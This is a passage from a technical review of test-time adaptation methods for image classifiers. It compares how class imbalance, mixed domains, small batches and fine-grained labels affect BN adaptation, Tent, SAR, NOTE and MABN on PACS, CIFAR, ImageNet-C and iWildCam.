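To measure how much class imbalance reduces accuracy, Zhang and colleagues removed test images from PACS so that each class was smaller than the one before it by a constant factor. The largest class was 10 times the size of the smallest in one version and 100 times in another. At 100:1, the largest of the seven classes makes up 54% of the images and the smallest about 0.5%, so a batch of 128 contains on average 69 images of the largest class and fewer than one of the smallest. The source model was a ResNet-18 trained with MixStyle. The table gives accuracy in percent.

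| Method | Batch size | Balanced | 10:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | any | 83.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| BN adaptation | 128 | 84.3 | 78.6 | 66.6 |
| BN adaptation | 32 | 83.3 | 78.1 | 66.8 |
| BN adaptation | 8 | 78.6 | 74.6 | 63.9 |
| Tent | 128 | 86.4 | 80.0 | 67.7 |
| Tent | 32 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 69.4 |
| Tent | 8 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 67.8 |

The source model's predictions do not depend on the batch, so its results decline only because the remaining images are harder on average. The effect of adaptation is the difference from the source model in the same column. With batches of 128, BN adaptation gains 1.2 points on balanced classes but loses 1.3 at 10:1 and 10.3 at 100:1. Tent gains 3.3 points on balanced classes and 0.1 at 10:1 but loses 9.2 at 100:1.

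With batches of eight images, BN adaptation loses 4.5 points even when classes are balanced, because the estimated means and variances are noisy. Larger batches reduce this noise but do not correct for class imbalance, since a larger sample from a skewed stream only gives a more precise estimate of the skewed mean. At 100:1 imbalance, BN adaptation scores 66.8% with batches of 32 images and 66.6% with batches of 128.

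At 100:1, BN adaptation loses the most accuracy on photos (13.2 points) and the least on paintings (7.4 points). The source model already classified 92.7% of these photos correctly, so the new statistics had little style error to remove and almost no gain to offset the harm they caused. On paintings at 10:1, BN adaptation still gained 1.4 points, which suggests that a useful style correction can outweigh a moderate imbalance.

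The few-shot method of Zhang and colleagues fits the normalization statistics to one labeled image per class and then freezes them, so the class mixture of later batches can't affect them. It beat the source model by 1.3 points on balanced classes, 1.4 at 10:1 imbalance and 1.5 at 100:1. Adapted statistics thus still help on imbalanced data if they come from a balanced sample.

The same experiment on VisDA did not reproduce the pattern. BN adaptation was 2.8 points below the source model on balanced classes, but 2.5 points above it at 10:1 and 0.6 points above at 100:1. The two datasets are hard to compare because the VisDA metric was average precision, not accuracy, and the source model's score fell by 10 points. Still, the PACS figures can't be used as a general rule for how much a given ratio lowers performance.

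### Label shift on unchanged photographs

PACS combines imbalance with a change of style. In TTAB, Zhao and colleagues removed the change of style altogether by testing on ordinary, uncorrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and varying only the class frequencies. They generated these with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of class shares that add up to 1. A parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. If α is the same for each of K classes, two images from the same draw belong to the same class with probability

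(α + 1) / (Kα + 1).

For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this gives 92% at α = 0.01, 55% at α = 0.1 and 18% at α = 1, compared with 10% when all classes are equally frequent. At α = 0.01, a draw therefore consists almost entirely of one class.

The table gives error rates in percent for the online version of each method where there is one.

| Method | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 7.8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
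| BN adaptation | 77.8 | 64.5 | 18.2 |
| Tent | 76.3 | 62.2 | 16.2 |
| SAR | 75.8 | 61.1 | 16.0 |
| SHOT | 39.1 | 30.0 | 10.7 |
| T3A | 15.9 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| TTT | 9.0 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| NOTE | 9.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| MEMO, episodic | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

Under the strongest skew, BN adaptation raises error from 7.8% to 77.8%. Tent and SAR are almost as bad, even when their settings are chosen using the test labels. Error rises far less with T3A, which does not change the normalization statistics. Most of the added error must therefore come from the new statistics, not from learning on unlabeled images.

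MEMO's error of 0.1% may be an artifact. Zhao and colleagues changed MEMO to make one joint update for a whole batch instead of treating each image separately. If nearly all images in a batch belong to one class, an update that drives every prediction toward that class gives almost no errors, and the oracle selection would keep it, even though the same behavior on a mixed batch would be collapse.

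A version of the test with CIFAR-100 separates the effect of skew from that of the number of classes. At α = 10, two images from the same draw share a class with a probability of 1.1%, hardly more than the 1% for equal classes, but BN adaptation still raised the error from 29.3% to 37.7%. At α = 1, the probability is about 2%, and the error rose from 31.2% to 41.9%. The increase in error grew only from 8.4 to 10.7 points. When there are many classes, each batch has an uneven mixture by chance, and shifting the underlying class frequencies adds comparatively little.

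Zhao and colleagues also tested whether class imbalance does harm when the training and test data are imbalanced in the same way. They kept a well-trained feature extractor, trained only the final classifier on imbalanced data, and tested on corrupted photographs. When the test set had the same class frequencies as the training set, BN adaptation lowered the error from 12.6% to 7.9%, and Tent lowered it to 7.0%. When the test classes were balanced, BN adaptation raised the error from 76.1% to 80.7%. An imbalanced test set is therefore not enough to make adaptation fail, and a mismatch with the training frequencies matters more. This is relevant to iWildCam, whose training data are also very imbalanced.

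### How entropy minimization favors frequent classes

Tent adds a second mechanism, which can be derived for two classes. Let z be the model's score for class A, so that it gives A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and predicts A when z is positive. The entropy of this prediction changes with the score at the rate

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p).

Lowering the entropy raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, whichever class is correct. But Tent adjusts parameters that all images share. Suppose one of these parameters, b, is added to every score. A gradient descent step of size η on the average entropy changes b by η times the average of z · p(1 − p).

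With five images at z = 1 and five at z = −1, the contributions cancel and b does not change. With nine at z = 1 and one at z = −1, b rises by 0.16η, which also raises the score of the single B image. After enough steps, that score passes zero, and the B image then pushes b upward too. Eventually the model collapses, predicting A for every image with high confidence.

The calculation involves only the predictions, so a model that predicts A too often can start the same process on balanced data. Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, measured this on CIFAR-100 photographs with added Gaussian noise. For each method, they computed the difference between the numbers of images assigned to the most and least frequently predicted classes. It was 46 for the source model on clean photographs and 956 on noisy ones, although the true classes were equally common. BN adaptation with statistics averaged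 over earlier test batches reduced the difference to 122 and raised accuracy from 27.0% to 58.0%. Tent, which also minimizes entropy, reached 62.2% with a similar correction of its statistics, but the difference grew to 270. When images of the same class tended to arrive together, the difference rose to 469 and accuracy fell to 57.1%.

Batch normalization partly hides this tendency. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu et al., 2023) proposes networks with group or layer normalization, which standardize each image separately and so remove the bias from the class mixture. With these networks, however, Tent collapsed on strongly corrupted ImageNet photographs, even though the classes arrived in random order. The gradients grew suddenly as the collapse began, then fell almost to zero because a fully confident model has no entropy left to reduce. With milder noise,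 the gradients stayed stable and the model worked well.

Their remedy, SAR, skips uncertain images and so avoids many of those that produce large gradients. It also restores the original parameters if the running average of the entropy falls suspiciously low. When Zhao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with group normalization on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, Tent raised the error from 78.3% to 86.6%, while SAR lowered it to 60.1%. But on elastically distorted photographs, SAR raised the error from 83.9% to 94.0%, so it makes failure less common but doesn't prevent it entirely.

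Collapse also depends on how long adaptation runs. In Zhang and colleagues' VisDA experiment, Tent with batches of eight scored 22.0 on balanced classes but 46.7 at 100:1 imbalance. One likely reason is that they created the imbalance by removing images, which shortened the stream and gave Tent fewer updates during which it could collapse.

### Reweighting, balanced memory and output correction

DELTA has one component to address each mechanism. The first replaces the current batch's statistics with running averages over the test batches received so far, so the statistics still cover earlier classes when images of one class arrive together. On CIFAR-100-C with images in such an order, BN adaptation alone reached 27.3% accuracy, far below the source model's 53.5%. Running averages raised it to 63.5%, close to the 64.8% that the same method reached on a shuffled stream.

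Combining running averages with Tent is harder. Simply using them for standardization reduced Tent's accuracy on the shuffled stream from 68.5% to 21.8%, because the gradient then ignores the effect of normalization and the parameters can grow without limit. Zhao, Chen and Xia therefore standardize with the batch statistics and apply a correction:

z′ = ((z − μ_batch)/σ_batch) · r + d, with r = σ_batch/σ_avg and d = (μ_batch − μ_avg)/σ_avg.

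The result equals (z − μ_avg)/σ_avg, but backpropagation treats r and d as constants and still passes gradients through the batch statistics. With this change, Tent reached 68.8% on the shuffled stream, and its score on the ordered stream rose from 23.7% to 64.1%.

The other component of DELTA reweights the entropy loss. It keeps a running estimate of how often the model predicts each class and gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the estimate for its predicted class. If the model has recently predicted "deer" four times as often as "ocelot", an image predicted to be a deer counts a quarter as much as one predicted to be an ocelot. On the noisy CIFAR-100 photographs, this raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.9% for the shuffled stream and from 57.1% to 60.4% for the ordered one. These gains are small compared with those from the running averages, which is further evidence that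 the statistics cause most of the harm.

Running averages do not correct for class imbalance across the full stream. If 90% of all images at a camera show deer, the long-run average is as skewed as that of a single batch. In the worked example, the split would settle at 1.8. These experiments do not test this case because the full stream was balanced.

*NOTE* (2022) addresses this by choosing which images to learn from. It keeps a memory about the size of one batch, in which images of other classes can replace some of those from the most common predicted class. A second rule, reservoir sampling, keeps the selection spread evenly over time. The network adapts to this balanced memory at regular intervals instead of to the latest batch. NOTE also uses its own normalization layers, which correct an image's statistics only when they fall outside the range expected from random variation.

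In Zhao and colleagues' test on unchanged photographs, NOTE's error under the strongest skew was 9.0%, only slightly above the source model's 7.8%. Its advantage is clearer when the images are also corrupted. On CIFAR-10-C with images of the same class close together, the source model had an error of 44.3%, BN adaptation 79.9% and NOTE 25.7%. NOTE used an ordinary batch-normalization network here, so most of the benefit can't come from its special layers. With those layers and its own training, the error fell further to 21.8%. On a well-mixed stream, NOTE's error was 24.0% and Tent's 21.7%, so balancing the memory slightly increases error when the classes are already even. NOTE also relies on predicted labels to balance the memory, so if a model labels most ocelots "deer", the memory will be less balanced than it appears.

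LAME avoids both mechanisms by leaving the network unchanged. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* after finding that existing methods sometimes failed catastrophically when their settings had been chosen for a different scenario. LAME repeatedly revises the class probabilities of a batch until they hardly change. The revisions give similar predictions to images with similar features, while a penalty keeps the predictions close to the original ones. This explains why LAME helped on FMoW-Time only when the images arrived sorted by class.

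Another form of output correction multiplies each class probability by an estimate of how common the class is. ROID, a method described in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), averages the predictions in a batch to obtain an estimated share p̂ for each class, then smooths it to

p̄ = (p̂ + γ) / (1 + γN),

where N is the number of classes and γ sets the strength of the smoothing. With ten classes and γ = 0.1, a class with an estimated share of 50% receives 0.30 and a class with no predictions receives 0.05. The correction can then favor the common class without excluding an animal that has not yet appeared.

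### Corrections on FMoW, DomainNet and Office-Home

Most of these fixes were tested on corrupted photographs. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) applied two general corrections to datasets more relevant to this report. It notes that the original versions of these datasets have little or no label shift. Differences in overall class frequencies therefore can't explain the weak results on the standard versions of Office-Home and DomainNet, although small batches may still be imbalanced by chance.

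To create label shift, they drew new class frequencies for each target domain from a Dirichlet distribution at four levels of severity, and kept the original frequencies as a fifth condition. Their α multiplies the original class shares, so its values are not comparable with those in TTAB. The test was offline: they adapted on 80% of each target domain and measured accuracy on the other 20%. They chose settings without target labels.

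The first correction, resampling, uses the model's predicted labels to draw an approximately equal number of target images per class for adaptation. The second, reweighting, multiplies the final class probabilities by estimated class frequencies. The estimate starts from the errors the model makes on held-out training-domain images. Suppose it labels 90% of A correctly and mistakes 20% of B for A. If it predicts A for 60% of the target images, the true share q of A should satisfy

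0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.6,

which gives q = 57%. This is only valid if the model makes the same kinds of errors in the new domain.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all levels of label shift.

| Method | FMoW | DomainNet | Office-Home | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 69.0 | 50.5 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Source model, reweighted | 70.3 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 77.9 |
| BN adaptation | 65.5 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 85.7 |
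| BN adaptation, resampled | 66.2 | 51.4 | 60.9 | 88.5 |
| BN adaptation, reweighted | 67.2 | 50.1 | 60.5 | 85.9 |
| BN adaptation, both | 65.6 | 49.8 | 60.4 | 89.3 |
| Tent | 66.6 | 51.1 | 60.8 | 82.5 |
| Tent, resampled | 66.7 | 51.8 | 60.9 | 87.8 |
| Tent, reweighted | 67.4 | 50.6 | 60.4 | 82.7 |
| Tent, both | 66.1 | 50.3 | 60.4 | 88.9 |

On Camelyon17, the two corrections together add 3.6 points to BN adaptation and 6.4 to Tent. The model can probably predict labels well enough to balance the data and estimate the class frequencies, because there are only two classes and new BN statistics can largely remove the shift.

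On DomainNet and Office-Home, resampling adds at most 0.7 points and reweighting lowers accuracy in every case. On DomainNet, it lowers even the source model's accuracy by 2.3 points. The change of style there probably alters which classes the model confuses, so the estimated class frequencies are wrong. FixMatch, which trains on labeled source images together with target images and their predicted labels, reached 58.0% on DomainNet with neither correction. This again suggests that, on drawings, better features matter more than corrected class frequencies.

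FMoW provides the clearest evidence against imbalance as the main explanation. Without correction, BN adaptation is 3.5 points below the source model. The best results for BN adaptation and Tent are still 1.8 and 1.6 points below it. These losses are close to the loss of about 1 point that Schirmer and colleagues found with nearly balanced batches of FMoW-Time, though the datasets and protocols differ. Label shift may account for about half of the loss in Garg and colleagues' test, but correcting for it does not produce a gain over the source model. Reweighting the unadapted model works better than any of the adapted versions.

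The averages may understate how useful adaptation is on new domains alone, because they include the original training domain as a target, where there is no change in appearance to correct, and mix mild label shifts with severe ones. Over all 11 image datasets, BN adaptation and Tent were mostly better than the source model under mild label shift but worse under severe shift. With both corrections, they were often the best methods in the most severe condition. Reweighting could slightly reduce their accuracy when the class frequencies had hardly changed.

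### How much of the iWildCam loss could be due to imbalance?

None of these controlled experiments includes iWildCam. Zhang and colleagues tested BN adaptation and Tent on it but varied class frequencies only on PACS and VisDA, and Garg and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. Any estimate of the effect of class imbalance on iWildCam therefore has to come from other datasets.

BN adaptation lowers macro F1 by only 0.5 points, and class imbalance could easily account for all of that loss. On PACS, an imbalance ratio of 10:1 turned a 1.2-point gain into a 1.3-point loss. But the 0.5-point loss may be due to chance, and the larger question is why adaptation recovers none of the accuracy that the model loses on new cameras.

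The few-shot method's statistics do not depend on how common each animal is, so its small gain on iWildCam suggests that class imbalance is not the main obstacle there. On PACS, the same method kept its full benefit at an imbalance ratio of 100:1. The comparison is imperfect because a single image of each animal is a small sample and the test cameras may need different corrections.

Class imbalance could be much worse at an individual camera. A batch pooled from all the test cameras may have class frequencies fairly close to those of the training data, while a batch from a single camera may contain only one species, as with the strongest skew on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with Tent's very low accuracy when Wu and colleagues treated each camera as a domain.

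A direct test would keep the network and test cameras fixed and compare BN adaptation on two streams, one with the natural class frequencies and one resampled to match those of the training data. The resampled stream would have to omit many rare species or repeat their images, because they have very few test images. Reporting both accuracy and macro F1 would show whether the errors fall on common or rare animals.

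## Experiments on mixed and small domains

Batch statistics can be unreliable when a model adapts to many wildlife cameras. If a test batch pools images from all cameras, it is large and varied, but its means and variances may not fit any one camera. Drawing each batch from a single camera avoids this mismatch, but the batch may contain few images and few species, so its statistics are noisy and reflect a skewed mix of classes.

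### Statistics pooled over two cameras

Suppose that a feature has a variance of 1 at each of two cameras, but a mean of −1 at one and +1 at the other. A batch with equal numbers of pictures from both has a mean of 0. Its variance is the variance within each camera plus the variance of the two means, or 1 + 1 = 2. After standardization, the camera means are

−1/√2 ≈ −0.71 and +1/√2 ≈ +0.71,

so the cameras still sit on either side of zero. The spread within each camera has shrunk by the same factor, and the two remain as far apart, relative to that spread, as they were before.

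Suppose half of the pictures from each camera show deer, centered 0.9 above that camera's mean, and half show ocelots, centered 0.9 below it. Each species has a standard deviation of 0.44, so the variance within each camera is still 1. The network predicts "deer" whenever the standardized value is above zero. With separate statistics for each camera, it labels 98% of the pictures correctly. With pooled statistics, the ocelots at the second camera are centered slightly above zero, and the network labels 59% of them as deer. At the first camera, it labels many deer as ocelots. Overall accuracy is 70%, and a larger pooled batch would not change this.

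Pooled statistics can still remove a shift that all the domains share. If the network had learned from images with a mean of 0 and the two cameras had means of 2 and 4, pooling would remove the common shift of 3 and leave only the difference between the cameras. On iWildCam there may be little common shift to remove, since the stored statistics already average over 243 training cameras.

Separate statistics avoid this problem but need enough images. The estimated mean of the feature has a standard error of 0.09 with 128 independent images and 0.29 with 12. The error would be even larger if the 12 images showed the same animal in front of the same tree, because they would not be independent.

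### Mixed corruptions

In the SAR paper, Niu and colleagues argue that each distribution should ideally have its own statistics, and they test what happens when a batch contains several distributions. They use ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the same 50,000 photographs at five levels of severity. Because these corruptions are artificial, the results support conclusions about wildlife cameras or satellite regions only by analogy.

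The comparison covers a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, another with group normalization, and a vision transformer with layer normalization. The last two standardize each image separately. With batch normalization, Tent and TTT always did worse when adapting to the mixture than they did on average when adapting to each corruption separately. With group or layer normalization, the two results were sometimes about equal, as for TTT on the ResNet and for Tent on the transformer at moderate severity.

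SAR itself runs on the networks without batch normalization. Its filter for uncertain images has a threshold of 0.4 · ln 1000 ≈ 2.8, where the maximum entropy for 1,000 classes is 6.9. To find weights that tolerate small changes, it computes the gradient g of the entropy for the remaining images and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the entropy fastest,

ε = ρ · g/‖g‖, with ρ = 0.05.

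It then computes a new gradient at this worse position and applies it to the original parameters.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, extend the method to SAR², which also monitors the network's features. It keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class and adds two penalties. One penalizes feature dimensions that carry the same information. The other takes the average of all the class averages, classifies it, and measures how far the resulting probabilities p′ are from uniform:

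I = log C + Σ p′_c log p′_c,

where C is the number of classes. With four classes, I is 0 if each receives a probability of 0.25 and about 1.2 if one receives 0.97. A high value means that the network favors one class even for a point midway between all of them, which is an early sign of collapse. Because the class averages persist between batches, SAR² can compute both penalties when a batch holds a single image.

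The table gives accuracy in percent. The mixed streams contain all 15 corruptions. In the last column, images arrive one at a time, with a separate run for each corruption at the highest severity.

| Network and method | Mixed, severity 5 | Mixed, severity 3 | Single images, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50, batch normalization** | 18.0 | 39.7 | 18.0 |
| Tent | 2.3 | 41.1 | 0.1 |
| EATA | 26.8 | 52.6 | 0.1 |
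| **ResNet-50, group normalization** | 30.6 | 54.0 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 13.4 | 33.1 | 21.5 |
| EATA | 38.1 | 56.1 | 36.5 |
| SAR | 38.3 | 57.4 | 34.5 |
| SAR² | 43.3 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| **Vision transformer, layer normalization** | 29.9 | 53.8 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 16.5 | 70.2 | 47.7 |
| EATA | 55.7 | 69.6 | 46.6 |
| SAR | 57.1 | 70.7 | 56.3 |
| SAR² | 61.2 | 72.9 | 67.4 |

Mixing greatly reduces the benefit for the network with batch normalization but doesn't always eliminate it. EATA still gains 8.8 points at the highest severity. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, which presented one corruption at a time, EATA gained about 30 points from almost the same starting accuracy. The settings differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of mixing. The remaining gain is consistent with the corruptions sharing part of their shift, since all of them move the features away from those of clean photographs.

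Group and layer normalization avoid the problem of pooled statistics, yet Tent performs worse than the unadapted model in three of the four mixed tests on networks that use them. The length of the stream may matter more than the mixture. A mixed stream contains 750,000 images, 15 times as many as a single corruption, and Niu and colleagues attribute the failures to instability over long runs.

A later experiment by Niu and colleagues supports this. They presented the corruptions one after another, with the images sorted by class, so no batch contained more than one corruption. The transformer averaged 47.3% accuracy when Tent started afresh for each corruption, but only 2.3% when the changes carried over, because it collapsed on the second corruption and never recovered. Tent can therefore fail over a long run even when no batch mixes domains.

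Most of SAR's advantage over Tent in the mixed test comes from skipping uncertain images. This step alone raises accuracy from 13.4% to 38.1% on the ResNet with group normalization and from 16.5% to 55.2% on the transformer. The search for stable parameters adds another 0.1 points on the ResNet and 1.9 on the transformer. With SAR's filter, one shared set of affine parameters nearly doubles the unadapted transformer's accuracy on a mix of 15 corruptions, so a mixture of domains doesn't always require a separate correction for each.

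SAR² gains another 4 to 5 points over SAR at the highest severity. It beats ReCAP, the best competing method in the comparison, by 1.8 points on both networks. SAR² used four to five times SAR's learning rate, so the new penalties may not explain all of the improvement over SAR.

The three networks differ in more than normalization. Before adaptation, the ResNet with group normalization is 12.6 points more accurate at the highest severity than the one with batch normalization, although their architectures are otherwise similar. Niu and colleagues used publicly available weights, so differences in training could affect both the starting accuracy and how well each network adapts.

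### Single images and small batches

With a batch size of one, Tent and EATA both fall to 0.1% accuracy on the network with batch normalization, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Tent also fell to 0.1% in the tests by Mounsaveng and colleagues. Niu and colleagues found that batch size had little effect on the other two networks under moderate noise.

TTT can use batch normalization with a single image because it makes 20 altered copies and treats them as a batch. On photographs with severe Gaussian noise, it reached 21.2% accuracy with one image at a time and 24.6% with 16 at a time, compared with 2.2% for the unadapted network. The copies vary less than a batch of different images, but they apparently provide usable statistics.

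Niu and colleagues also tested adaptation to one image at a time on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. These images are closer to PACS and DomainNet than images with added noise or blur are. Tent lowered the accuracy of the network with batch normalization from 36.2% to 0.6%. With group normalization, Tent raised accuracy from 40.8% to 42.2%, and SAR² raised it to 49.9%. On the transformer, Tent lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 40.5%, while SAR² raised it to 62.8%. Adaptation to drawings can therefore work with single images, given a suitable network and method. These tests do not isolate the effect of mixing several drawing styles.

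### Adapting once for each camera

Two methods tested on WILDS treat each camera, hospital, or combination of region and year as a separate domain, and adapt to each domain once, using a few unlabeled images. Unlike ARM, during training they test the adapted model on other images from the same domain, which favors changes that suit the whole domain.

According to Wu and colleagues, Meta-DMoE trains a group of teacher networks on the source domains. Given some images from a new domain, it extracts relevant knowledge from the teachers and transfers it to a single network. Wu and colleagues object that the teachers limit what the adapted network can learn, and that more source domains require more teachers, which slows adaptation.

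Their own method, MABN (Meta-Adaptive Batch Normalization), uses one network with an additional output branch for a task that needs no labels. The task is BYOL, in which the network learns to produce matching features for differently altered copies of an image. The procedure is as follows:

1. The network learns to classify images from all source domains together, and learns the BYOL task at the same time.
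2. MABN freezes the weights and the stored means and variances. Only the affine parameters γ and β of the normalization layers can still change.
3. It picks a source domain, draws a few images without their labels, and takes a gradient step on the BYOL loss. This gives adapted parameters γ̃ and β̃.
4. It tests these adapted parameters on other, labeled images from the same domain, and changes the original γ and β so that the result after adaptation improves.
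5. After many repetitions, the network is ready for use. At each new camera, MABN repeats step 3 with 12 unlabeled pictures and then discards the additional branch. For the other WILDS datasets, it uses 32 images per domain.

Keeping the stored statistics does not limit the corrections that MABN can make. If a domain has mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t, setting

γ̃ = γσ/σ_t and β̃ = β + γ(μ − μ_t)/σ_t

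gives exactly the same output as replacing the stored μ and σ with the new values. The difference lies in how the method chooses the correction. BN adaptation takes it directly from the sample, noise included. MABN takes a small step from a starting point that it has prepared for such steps.

The table compares both methods with ordinary training. The figures are percentages except for PovertyMap, and ± gives the standard deviation over training runs.

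| Dataset and metric | Ordinary training | Meta-DMoE | MABN |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, accuracy | 71.6 ± 2.5 | 77.2 ± 0.3 | 78.4 ± 0.6 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 34.0 ± 0.6 | 38.3 ± 1.2 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 91.4 ± 1.5 | 92.4 ± 1.9 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 29.8 ± 0.4 | 32.7 ± 0.2 |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.3 ± 1.25 | 35.4 ± 0.58 | 36.6 ± 0.41 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 53.0 ± 0.55 | 52.5 ± 0.18 | 53.2 ± 0.52 |
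| PovertyMap, worst-case correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.05 |
| PovertyMap, overall correlation | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.04 |

MABN scores higher in every row, but the scores combine the effects of training and adaptation. On Camelyon17, which has a single test hospital, BN adaptation alone reaches 89.9%, so MABN's special training adds little there.

On FMoW, average accuracy is almost unchanged, but accuracy in the worst region rises by 4.3 points. This could mean that a separate correction helps the weakest region most. However, Wu and colleagues report no FMoW score for MABN before adaptation, and PAIR, which balances several objectives during training, reaches 35.4% in the worst region. Better training could therefore explain most of the improvement.

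On the full DomainNet, MABN averages 45.5% accuracy when it trains on five styles and adapts to the sixth, compared with 44.2% for Meta-DMoE and 35.5% for ARM. The comparison doesn't include an unadapted network, so it can't show how much of MABN's accuracy comes from adapting to images of the new style.

### Statistics and affine parameters on iWildCam

Wu and colleagues measured each stage of MABN separately on iWildCam. In the table, "prepared" networks are those trained in steps 3 and 4.

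| Training | Changed at each test camera | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | nothing | 68.7 | 31.3 |
| With BYOL | nothing | 70.5 | 33.2 |
| With BYOL | whole batch-normalization layers | 68.2 | 30.5 |
| With BYOL | γ and β | 71.1 | 33.9 |
| Prepared | nothing | 74.7 | 36.8 |
| Prepared | γ and β | 78.4 | 38.3 |
| Prepared, all weights | all weights | 72.0 | 29.4 |

The full method improves on the first row by 7.0 points in macro F1 and 9.7 points in accuracy. Adaptation at the test cameras contributes only 1.5 points of the F1 gain and 3.7 points of the accuracy gain, so the prepared network is considerably better on new cameras even without adaptation.

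Without this preparation, adapting γ and β adds less than a point, and adapting the whole layers, including their statistics, lowers both scores by more than 2 points. Twelve pictures seem to be too few for reliable statistics. Wu and colleagues also found that the prepared network improved with even one picture and improved further with more, while more pictures did not consistently help an unprepared network.

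The choice of side task also affects performance. With rotation prediction instead of BYOL, the full method reached only 72.8% accuracy and 33.0% macro F1.

The network Tent started from on iWildCam is unspecified. If it was the prepared one, changing only γ and β raised accuracy by 1.2 points to 75.9% and lowered macro F1 by 0.4 points to 36.4%.

Tent's score of 33.3 on the whole layers was given earlier as an accuracy, but it is more likely a macro F1. When MABN was followed by Tent on the whole layers, macro F1 fell to 31.9% while accuracy stayed at 75.8%. Tent's score is therefore weak evidence that statistics from a single camera greatly reduce overall accuracy, although they appear to worsen performance on rare species.

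Combining MABN with Tent applied only to γ and β gave the best scores, 79.7% accuracy and 38.9% macro F1. Entropy minimization can apparently improve results slightly once the network has adapted to the right camera.

### Parameters from the wrong camera

Wu and colleagues tested whether the gain from adaptation was a general improvement that would suit any new camera by giving each test camera the adapted γ and β of another, chosen at random. Accuracy fell from 78.4% with each camera's own parameters to 72.4%, and macro F1 fell from 38.3% to 33.3%. Both are below the unadapted network's scores of 74.7% and 36.8%.

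Using another camera's correction is worse than using none, so the correction must contain information about the individual camera. This is the most direct evidence from field data that domains can need different corrections. It also makes a single correction for all 48 cameras look unpromising, but Wu and colleagues did not test one computed from a mixed sample.

The parameters may correct for the light and vegetation at the site, as intended, but they may also favor the species that are common there, since the 12 pictures show which animals those are. The experiment does not separate these two effects, though accuracy rose more than macro F1, which would fit the second. One could separate them by adapting to pictures without animals, or by choosing pictures with the same mix of species at every camera.

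To correct for each camera, MABN needs labeled images from many source domains, a record of which domain each image came from, and a special round of training. It therefore can't improve a finished network whose training data are unavailable, which is the situation test-time adaptation was meant to handle. The corrections need little storage because γ and β make up a very small part of the network.

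The user must also know which camera took each test picture. Camera traps usually make this easy, but a stream of drawings from the internet may carry no such label. If errors assign pictures to other cameras at random, the swap results imply that adaptation would still raise accuracy with up to about 60% of the pictures misassigned. A similar calculation for macro F1 gives about 30%, but this is a rough estimate because macro F1 is not a simple average over pictures.

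## Analysis of fine-grained labels

Fine-grained labels could also explain why Tent gains so little on iWildCam. A model for PACS has to distinguish dogs from guitars, while a wildlife model may have to distinguish two kinds of antelope. When many classes look alike, the model's top prediction is more often wrong. Tent raises the model's confidence in that prediction, so it may reinforce errors. This hypothesis combines the number of classes with their similarity, which may have different effects.

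### One entropy step on three similar species

Suppose a model gives a picture the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for species A, B and C. The entropy H is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the logit of a class (its score before conversion into a probability) is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H).

Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction. The table shows a step of size 1 applied directly to the logits.

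| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Gradient | −0.066 | −0.011 | +0.076 |
| Change in logit | +0.066 | +0.011 | −0.076 |
| Probability after | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The entropy minimization step raises the logit of class A most and lowers the logit of class C. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) states the general rule that minimizing entropy raises the probability of the most probable class and lowers the combined probability of the others.

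If the model is well calibrated, A is the right answer for only 40% of such pictures. A single small step does little damage, because the gains on pictures of A almost exactly offset the losses on pictures of B and C. But after many steps, the model would be nearly certain of an answer that is wrong 60% of the time.

The step also never changes the prediction for this picture, because the leading class's logit always rises the most. Tent can therefore change accuracy only through the parameters that images share. Clear images change the logits more than ambiguous ones. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the leading logit would rise by 0.25, nearly four times as much as in the example. The effect on the parameters may differ, because it also depends on how sensitive the logits are to them.

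### How wrong predictions can still help

*The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Tent needs correct predictions by adapting a network on one part of a set of ImageNet photographs with moderate Gaussian noise and measuring accuracy on another. Adapting on all images in the first part raised accuracy by 12.38 points. Accuracy still rose by 10.50 points after removing the 45% of images that the network had initially classified correctly. It rose by 7.88 points even when adapting only on images whose true class was not among the network's top ten predictions.

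A condition derived in *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) helps explain this. For two classes, labeled +1 and −1, let v be an image's feature vector, ŷ its predicted label, and m₊ and m₋ the average features of the classes. An entropy step on this image brings the classes closer together if

ŷ v · (m₊ − m₋) < 0.

The true label does not appear in the condition. Suppose the first feature measures stripes and the second measures green background, with class averages of (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. The model scores an image as stripes plus half the background value, and predicts A if the result is positive. It wrongly labels two pictures of B as A:

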